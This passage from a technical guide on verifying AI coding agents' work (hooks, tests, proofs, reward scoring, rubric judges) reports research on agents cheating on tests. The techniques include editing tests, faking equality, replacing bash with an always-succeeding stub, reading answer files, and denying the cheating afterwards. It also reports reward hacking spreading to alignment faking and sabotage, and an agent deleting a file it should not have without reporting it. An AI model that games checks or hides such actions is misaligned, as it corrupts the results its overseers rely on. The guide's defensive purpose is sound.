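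A better script would count refusals for each task. After the third, say, it could record the task as failed, release the worker and prompt the orchestrator to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. The limit of three is arbitrary. A higher limit gives workers more chances to fix real mistakes but wastes more time on broken tests.

The opposite problem is a hook that stops working and lets everything through. By default, Claude Code carries out most actions if the hook crashes, takes too long or returns an answer it can't read. Even an exit code of 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, normally lets the action go ahead. A mistyped file path could therefore switch off a check for all 200 workers.

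The `onFailure` setting can block a tool call when a hook that runs before the call fails. A hook that protects the live database should use it, even though a broken script would then stop the workers from using the database until someone repaired the script. The setting has no effect on hooks that run when a task completes, a subagent stops or a teammate goes idle. A refusal at those points sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic explains that Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

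Completion hooks can also fail in less obvious ways. They time out after ten minutes by default, so a task may close without a verdict if its tests take longer. Claude Code also treats a hook's refusal as a malfunction if the only output is an error about a missing file, so a script that correctly reports that a worker forgot to create a file could let the task close.

For these reasons, the program that merges the modules should require both a completed task and a saved test result showing that this exact version of the module passed. If the hook crashes, there is no result and the module waits. The saved results also make the crash easy to notice. If workers have closed 2,000 tasks but there are only 1,850 passing results, 150 modules still need checking.

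## Checking results with tests, final states and proofs

A hook can restrict the sales tax worker to its own file, but the finished module may still calculate the wrong tax. A program can check the module by running tests on it, comparing the state it leaves behind with an expected state, or verifying a mathematical proof about the code.

### What a pass establishes

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, applies such tests to repairs of open-source software. Each task comes from a problem that developers have already fixed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an agent's change must pass every test in two sets, neither of which the agent sees. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. Tests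 in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there shows that the change has damaged other features.

A pass means that the code gave the right outputs on the tested inputs. Suppose a module in the billing port has a fault that affects one invoice in 1,000. If the 500 recorded invoices are a random sample, there is a 61% chance that none of them reveals the fault (0.999^500). Catching it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 invoices. Someone who chooses the test cases can do better than a random sample, but only for the cases they think of.

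Comparing final states suits work that changes files or a database. After a trial month-end run, a program can compare each customer's balance with the balance the old system produced. As in the refund example, a match doesn't show whether the agents broke a rule along the way. The designer also has to decide which parts of the state must match. If the comparison includes the time each record was saved, it will reject every correct run. If it covers only the company's total revenue, two errors that cancel out will pass.

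*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of overly strict comparisons from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of office work on a computer. In one task, the agent finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. A program compares the result with a single reference file and gives 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1. In another task, an agent that schedules a meeting at a slightly wrong time gets the same score as one that does nothing.

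Checks can also be far too lenient, even when they look sound. Shi and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used coding models to write 603 checks for office tasks, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. The team then corrupted the most important number in the deliverable for 38 of the tasks, and none of the checks failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with so many other items that the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

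Shi and colleagues recommend deliberately adding errors to good work to test whether each check detects them, which programmers call mutation testing. In the billing port, someone could change one tax rate in a correct module and confirm that its tests fail. Shi and colleagues also recommend making the key facts strict pass-or-fail conditions.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. The agent writes the code, a precise statement about what the code does, and a proof in a language such as Lean or Dafny. A proof checker then verifies that each step of the proof follows from the ones before. For example, if a module splits an invoice's discount among the items, the statement could be that the item discounts always add up to the invoice discount. Once the checker accepts the proof, this holds for every combination of prices, as long as the statement describes the real code accurately.

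But a module that puts the whole discount on the first item also satisfies that statement. The company wanted each item to get its proportional share, but nobody wrote that down, and the checker can't detect the omission because it checks the proof only against the statement. A person therefore still has to read the statement, though not the proof, which can be much longer. The program that runs the checker must also reject unfinished proofs and unapproved assumptions. Lean, for example, lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder and normally gives only a warning.

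### Turning a verdict into a training score

The simplest verifiable reward for a deliverable y on a task x is:

r(x, y) = 1 if y passes the check for x, and 0 if it fails.

One common way to train on these scores is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

normalised score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

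Suppose the model ports the sales tax module eight times and two attempts pass.

1. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.
2. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73.
3. Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make the words and tool calls in the passing attempts more likely, and those in the failing attempts less likely. The size of the score sets the strength of the push.

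If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

If one of the six wrong attempts passes by mistake, three attempts have a reward of 1, the average rises to 0.375, and each of the three gets a normalised score of 1.29. Training then pushes the model towards the wrong attempt as strongly as towards each of the right ones, and pushes it towards the right ones less strongly than before.

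### How one check's errors add up

Let p be the share of modules that are correct, a the false-accept rate and b the false-reject rate. The check accepts a share 1 − b of the correct modules and a share a of the wrong ones:

accepted share = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

In the billing port, p is 0.7. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.02, the accepted share is 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.716, or 1,432 of the 2,000 modules.

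| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct modules | 1,372 | 28 | 1,400 |
| Wrong modules | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 1,432 | 568 | 2,000 |

The pass rate of 71.6% is close to the true rate of 70%, but only because the 60 false accepts and 28 false rejects partly cancel out. The 60 wrongly accepted modules look the same as the other accepted ones until someone finds their faults.

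A manager who knows both error rates can calculate p from the pass rate: p = (pass rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b). The false-accept rate, a, is usually uncertain. With the same 71.6% pass rate, p would be about 72% if a were 0.05, but only 66% if a were 0.2. If a and b add up to 1, the check accepts the same share of good and bad work, so the pass rate doesn't depend on quality.

Repeated attempts make false accepts more likely. If a worker submits five different wrong versions of a module, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Suppose 200 of the modules depend on an old billing rule that no agent understands. The check would wrongly accept about 20 of them if each worker had one try, and about 82 if each had five.

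The real figure could be higher or lower. A deterministic check gives the same result for the same code, so five versions that share a fault will all pass if the tests miss it and all fail if they catch it. A worker that reads the error messages can also adapt its code to the tests without understanding the rule. At a minimum, the team should record how many attempts each module took, and a person should start by reading those that passed on the fifth try.

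### Errors that a model can learn

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the work is correct, while systematic errors also depend on some other property, such as the work's format or a keyword.

With random errors at the rates above, a correct module passes 98% of the time and a wrong one 10%. Correct work still gets a higher reward on average, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.88, which is 1 − a − b. Subtracting the group average removes the undeserved reward that all wrong attempts share. The model therefore learns in the right direction, but more slowly. It can't increase its reward by aiming for the errors, because nothing in its work triggers them.

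A systematic error can start at the same 10% rate but have a very different effect. Suppose one in ten wrong modules looks up the answers in a stored list of the recorded invoices and their correct totals, instead of calculating them. These modules always pass and all other wrong modules fail, so the false-accept rate is 10%. The lookup trick gets the same reward as correct code, so training may make it more common. If half of the wrong modules come to use it, the false-accept rate rises to 50%, even though the check hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

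Systematic false rejects also affect what a model learns. If the tests expect a function with a particular name, the model can learn to guess that name, and correct solutions with other names become less common.

### What audits of real tests found

In 2024, OpenAI's engineers and outside experts reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove those with bad tests, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of these tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

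In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing program use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the description, so many working solutions fail at the import, before their behavior is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

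OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't select may also have flaws.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

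Leading models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

Tests can also pass changes that a project's maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes were written by AI. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by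 68%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

That doesn't mean half of the passing changes were wrong. Some had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Others were clearly false accepts because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

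METR also looked for false rejects, and found changes that a maintainer would have accepted in only 1 of 27 tasks. This result may differ from OpenAI's audit because METR's sample was small and OpenAI deliberately looked for tasks where models often fail. For the billing port, both results are reasons to read samples of both accepted and rejected modules, because the pass rate alone doesn't reveal false accepts or false rejects.

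### When an agent cheats

The errors above can happen without any attempt to exploit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures deliberate exploitation by altering the tests for ordinary coding tasks, either changing one expected answer or adding a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that follows these instructions fails the altered tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

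GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter, single-file programming problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. The agents cheated in four main ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They recognised the test's input and returned the answer it expected.
- They counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call.
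- They returned an object that reported itself as equal to anything the test compared it with.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Instructions made a large difference on the shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the tasks with contradictory tests when the prompt asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report any flawed test. The second prompt helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting agents end those tasks by submitting a request for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A worker in the billing port should have the same option, particularly since some of its tests will be faulty.

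Other researchers leave a way to cheat in tasks that an agent can also solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method doesn't need a judge to recognise cheating, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes.

Agents can pass even a seemingly foolproof check by cheating. In many cybersecurity tests, the agent must find a secret string called a flag, and a program checks for an exact match. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited the transcripts. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passing attempts, they had searched the web for published solutions or read the flag from the testing system's files. If every honest solution passed, the formula above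 gives a false-accept rate of about 21%, even though the program compared the strings correctly every time.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Some cheating also moved from web searches to probing the test system.

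The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the agent kept trying and wrote code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems.

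The most recent comparison covers 20 models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
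| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also counts misbehavior other than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A company can use the table to choose a model, but for both reasons it shouldn't multiply these rates by 2,000 to predict how many billing modules will involve cheating.

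Whether agents cheat also depends on what work they believe will be accepted. In Vaid's experiments, after agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' cheats to copy.

### What models learn from successful cheating

If cheating earns a reward in training, the harm may extend beyond bad code. Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known evidence in November 2025. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise that study and compare it with their own in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Anthropic first trained a model on documents about ways to cheat, then on coding tasks from its production training. The model learned to cheat, and in tests unrelated to coding scores it also pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

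Three measures reduced the wider harm: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't come to associate cheating with disobedience.

Later results are less consistent. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models, which cheated reliably but only occasionally misbehaved in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without first giving them documents about cheating. Both learned to cheat and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other bad behaviour, even on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The documents may explain the difference, because they could teach a model to associate cheating with bad character. But Yudelson and Ivanov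 warn that their training may have been too short or too weak to produce wider misbehaviour.

In their experiment, some tasks also had many tests that the model couldn't overwrite, and a test passed if its command ended with exit code 0. GPT-OSS learned to defeat these tests by replacing `bash`, the program that runs the commands, with a fake that always returned 0. The billing port's acceptance tests should therefore run on a separate machine with a clean copy of every tool, and only the worker's module should be copied onto it.

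### Hidden tests and their limits

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The few remaining passes mostly came from agents that had made their code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. However, the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

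Read-only access to the tests restored the honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from recognising test inputs or faking equality. Using both visible and hidden tests is a reasonable compromise. In the billing port, workers could use 400 of the recorded invoices while they work, and the merging program could run the other 100 once at the end. A module that looks up stored totals would pass on the 400 and fail on most of the 100. If many modules pass the first set but fail the second, the workers may be cheating or writing code that fits the visible cases too closely.

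Hidden tests gradually become less useful as agents receive feedback on them. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. The agents could see those tests, but when a test is hidden, feedback can also reveal the answer, for example if an error message includes the expected total. Even if the message is only "failed", a worker can narrow down the answer over many attempts. The merging program should therefore return as little detail as possible, and the team should replace hidden invoices that workers have been tested on repeatedly.

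The answers can also leak in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to write two financial risk reports and copied them word for word from a file of expected answers it had found. Answers to public benchmarks can also leak through a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. The company's private invoices are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, but the workers must not have access to the folder that holds the hidden ones.

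Hiding a test doesn't make it more thorough, either. If none of the 500 invoices includes a foreign-currency refund, a module that mishandles those refunds will pass both sets.

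## Writing rubrics and giving the judge its evidence

Tests can show whether the new sales tax module calculates the right tax, but not whether a finance manager could act on the migration report. A judge with a rubric assesses that, and its verdict depends on how the criteria are worded and what the judge can read.

### Wording a criterion so that two graders agree

Suppose the first draft of the report's rubric includes the criterion "The report explains the risks clearly and completely". One grader might fail a report for its dense prose, while another might pass it because it mentions every risk.

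*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, and this criterion fails in three of them. It combines two requirements in one verdict. "Clearly" is subjective because the criterion doesn't define it, and "completely" has no reference because the grader has no list of risks to compare the report with.

A better criterion tests one condition, has a yes-or-no answer and names a fixed reference. Suppose the test results list 14 known differences between the old and new billing systems, along with the customers each one affects. Five of the differences change customers' bills. A program has already confirmed that the report has an entry for all 14. Three criteria can replace the vague one:

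| Criterion | Reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry describes the same change in behaviour as the test results | The list of 14 differences | 3 |
| For every difference that changes bills, the report names the customers affected | The customers listed for those five differences | 2 |
| For every difference that changes bills, the report gives the finance team a specific action | "Hold these invoices until 3 May" counts, "monitor closely" doesn't | 2 |

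The examples in the last row define "specific", which would otherwise be as vague as "clearly".

A criterion can be too precise. One that requires a section headed "Risks" would fail a good report that calls the section "Known problems". Aich and colleagues call such criteria rigid, and they also warn against criteria that reward quantity, such as "lists at least ten risks", because an agent can meet them by padding the list.

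Criteria also shouldn't overlap. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of how well models handle Saudi dialect and culture, applies this rule to its rubrics. Shi and colleagues found a task whose rubric scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so one right answer earned credit three times.

*RubricBench* (2026) is a collection of human-written rubrics with 2 to 10 yes-or-no items per task. Annotators wrote the items without seeing any answers, so that they couldn't tailor them to a particular answer. They included requirements that the task only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

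Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one deliverable, and it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175, so a program should still check exact answers such as counts.

### Weights and the total score

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use weights of 1 for nice-to-have criteria, 2 for important ones and 3 for essential ones. If sᵢ is 1 when the work meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the total is:

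score = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

A migration report that names the right customers and actions but describes one difference wrongly scores (2 + 2) ÷ (3 + 2 + 2) = 0.57. The same mistake lowers the score much less in a longer rubric. With 17 more criteria of weight 2, all of which the report meets, the score is 38 ÷ 41, or 0.93.

Aich and colleagues measured this effect in 60 rubrics written by experts. On average, work that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would keep 95% of its score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank, less essential criteria tended to carry more points. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing all five members of an "expert panel". The results therefore show a disagreement between the model and the human experts who wrote the rubrics, and the human experts may have been right.

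Asking a model to proofread a rubric doesn't work well either. Aich and colleagues planted one kind of defect in each of 480 rubrics and mixed in 60 originals. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly diagnosed 57% of them. It found fault with most of the originals, although some of those may have had real flaws. It also missed the defect in all 60 rubrics whose criteria had lost their references, which is the same defect as in a criterion that relies on the word "completely".

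Some rubrics include negative criteria, which describe a mistake and subtract points if the work contains it. Marking one of these "met" means the work contains the mistake, which is easy to get backwards. It's usually safer to describe correct work, for example by writing "Every difference in the report appears in the test results" instead of "The report invents differences".

### What the judge can see

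A judge can get its evidence in three main ways:

- **The transcript alone.** This shows what the agent did and in what order, but not how the finished files look.
- **A text snapshot.** A program finds the files that changed, extracts their text and passes it to the judge. The judge sees the result, but loses whatever the extraction drops, such as charts, layout or spreadsheet formulas.
- **The agent's own environment.** The judge is itself an agent. It opens the original files, runs code and queries the same databases, and decides what to look at for each criterion.

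Lost evidence can produce false accepts as well as false rejects. In a test by Shi and colleagues, a judge gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5 because the extraction had left out its charts. The judge still marked the criteria about the charts as met, though it noted that it couldn't verify them. After the team added a model that could process images, the same memo scored 0.98, and the judge caught a chart in another memo that showed a loss as a gain.

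A judge in the agent's environment needs read-only access, or it could change the work it is grading. In the billing port, the judge might recalculate a spreadsheet and save the corrected version over the worker's. Gandalf, an open-source judge from Handshake AI, starts only after the agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the agent's work or the environment's data.

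### Four judging systems on bankers' work

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared Gandalf with three other systems on 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet and presenting it in slides. A typical task would take a banker about five hours. Experts wrote between 67 and 128 criteria per task, 2,464 in all.

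An agent did each task once. Two bankers then separately marked every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer settled the rest. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria.

A judge that marked everything as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single problem. Dücker and colleagues instead used F1 on unmet criteria, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge finds:

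F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The judge that marks everything as met scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the results for all four systems, each using Gemini 3 Flash. A pass means grading all 24 tasks once.

| System | What the judge gets | F1 | Wrong verdicts | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's environment, read-only | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 |
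| Archipelago | Text from the changed files | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The transcript | Below 0.864 | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a fixed series of steps | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 |

The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago could be due to chance, but Gandalf costs much less to run. Archipelago and AutoRubric send the evidence to the model again for every criterion, whereas Gandalf opens a file once and uses it for many criteria.

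The kind of criterion mattered more than the choice among the three best systems:

| Kind of criterion | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches the source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Required sections and files exist | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| The accounting follows convention | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
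| Linked values agree across files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| The layout and style are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

Opening the original files didn't help Gandalf trace values from one file to another. The migration report needs that kind of check because its claims must match the test results. A program should make as many of those comparisons as it can.

Text snapshots did much worse on a second set of tasks, in which a personal assistant sent messages and made bookings. Archipelago got 21.8% of those verdicts wrong, compared with 7.6% for AutoRubric and 5.3% for Gandalf. A sent message may leave no trace in the agent's files, but the transcript records it. AutoRubric also cost less on these tasks, at $1.43 per pass compared with $7.68 for Gandalf. A transcript may be all the evidence a judge needs when the work consists mainly of actions.

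Dücker and colleagues expected Gandalf to benefit from a page of general guidance on banking conventions and from access to the agent's specialised tools for looking up market data and company filings. Neither addition measurably changed F1, which stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 with one, both or neither. The guidance only made the judge stricter, so it found more unmet criteria but also rejected more good work.

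This result may have occurred because many of the criteria stated the expected value, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn", and the agents had saved the market data they found to files the judge could read. Guidance could matter more for a rubric that doesn't state expected values.

A competing system, RewardKit, also puts an agent in the environment to judge the work. It matched Gandalf's accuracy with three of four models, was slightly less accurate with the fourth, and cost 24 to 44% less with all four. So the accuracy probably comes mostly from letting the judge explore the files, and any well-built system that does this may be about as accurate.

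### Making the judge prove its claims

A judge with full access can still look in the wrong place or accept an agent's unverified claim that it finished the job. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a system that separates finding evidence from checking it.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the bank data.

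1. A small model groups the criteria that are likely to need the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator model searches the transcript and the saved files in small pieces. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the bank data.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of its source.
4. A program retrieves the source. If the claim is an exact value, a program compares the two. Otherwise, a separate model call decides whether the source supports the claim. That call gets only the claim and the source, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.
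5. The investigator proposes a verdict of "unmet". The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and saves those claims with the verdict.

A person who doubts the verdict can then go straight to the two figures, without reading the transcript.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had marked. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 and cost $298, while Gandalf reached 0.92 and cost $388. Sauron also beat Gandalf with each of the other seven models.

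The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Gandalf ran with its default inputs, which don't include the transcript, whereas Dücker and colleagues had provided it in their banking test. The gap was widest on criteria about the agent's process, such as whether it consulted the right account first, and judging these often requires the transcript. Scale AI, which developed Sauron, also competes with Handshake AI, and each company's study favoured its own system.

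A second test did include a version of Gandalf that had the transcript. Sanayei and colleagues edited the records of finished tasks to plant 13 kinds of failure, such as a claim about an action the agent never took. They paired each edited record with a clean one.

| System | Planted failures judged correctly | Clean records judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf with the transcript | 74% | 7% |
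| Gandalf without the transcript | 52% | 43% |

Gandalf did much better with the transcript, but still missed many cases in which the transcript and the saved data disagreed. The planted failures didn't include any that arise between agents in a team, such as one agent relying on another's false report.

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron to measure what each contributed. Removing the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15 on a test set that included many of the planted failures. Removing the checks on claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. A team on a tight budget should therefore give the judge both the transcript and the files before paying for a second model to check its claims.

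Sauron and the human graders disagreed on 65 verdicts. In 62 of them, they disagreed about how to read the criterion, not about what the evidence showed. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026, and the report said "May 22". Sauron marked the criterion as unmet, and the human graders marked it as met. Once a judge has good evidence, better-worded criteria may improve its accuracy more than a better model would.

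### Rubrics written by an agent

Experts can write a careful rubric for one migration report, but not for 2,000 modules. Raghavendra and colleagues had an agent write them for software repairs. The agent reads the description of the problem, explores the code and writes a weighted checklist under four headings:

- whether the change is small and in the right place
- whether it does what the description asks
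- whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening the tests
- whether it will run properly

Another model then grades each proposed repair against the checklist without running any code.

Exploring the code makes the criteria more specific. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account of the work, a model without access to the code writes that a repair "should touch the right code path and fix the filtering behavior". With access, it names the file to change, the function whose interface must stay the same and the unusual input the repair must handle. A judge can check those details far more easily. By the standards above, though, the new criterion should be split into three, and the part that names the file would fail a correct repair made elsewhere.

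To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had a model write 16 repairs for each of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then used different methods to pick one. With repairs from the small model Qwen3-32B, a random choice passed the benchmark's hidden tests 22.6% of the time. Tests written by an agent raised this to 33.6%, a judge that simply rated each repair to 37.1%, and agent-written rubrics to 40.6%. A perfect choice would have reached 51.4%. When the model wrote the rubrics without access to the code, the result fell by 4 percentage points for these repairs and by 1.4 points for repairs from a stronger coding model.

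The rubrics were sometimes too rigid. Repairs by the projects' own developers all passed the tests but averaged only 0.82 with rubrics from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They often lost points for making the change somewhere other than where the rubric specified. For repairs that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric-based objections as useful, for example when a repair hid a symptom without fixing its cause. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too strict or mistaken. GPT-5 had also graded the repairs, so a person might have classed the objections differently.

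Raghavendra and colleagues didn't compare these rubrics with expert-written ones, but studies of other tasks favour expert-written rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones made judges 27% more accurate on average. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models write weak rubrics when given only the question. Giving them related material helped them cover more of what mattered but also led to more overlapping criteria, and their rubrics were still worse than human-written ones.

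Cost is the main argument for using an agent. A rubric cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents to apply to one repair. At those prices, writing a separate rubric for each of the 2,000 modules would cost about $490, and grading every module once would add $6. A sensible split would be for someone in finance to write the rubric for the migration report and an agent to draft rubrics on whether the modules are easy to maintain. An engineer could then edit a sample of the drafts and add any recurring faults to the agent's instructions.

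### Criteria per session, choice of model and missing evidence

Grading more criteria in one session saves money, because the judge can reuse what it has already read. In the banking study, when the number of criteria per session fell from 64 to 16, Gandalf's F1 rose from 0.858 to 0.880 and its cost per pass rose from $9.87 to $25.72. Going down to 4 raised the cost to $71.85 without improving F1. About 16 is a reasonable starting point, or 50 if money is tight. Grouping criteria that need the same files also helps. When Sanayei and colleagues gave each criterion its own session instead, Sauron cost 63% more and was no more accurate.

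A newer or more expensive model isn't always a better judge. These are some of the models that Dücker and colleagues tried in Gandalf:

| Model | F1 | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted about 14% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 7% of the met ones. GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly accepted about 3% and wrongly rejected about 16%. GPT-6.1-Sol, the stricter model, would suit a final check on the migration report, where a false accept could mislead the company's managers. Gemini 3 Flash, the more lenient one, would suit a first review of 2,000 modules, where false rejects would send many workers back to fix code that was already good.

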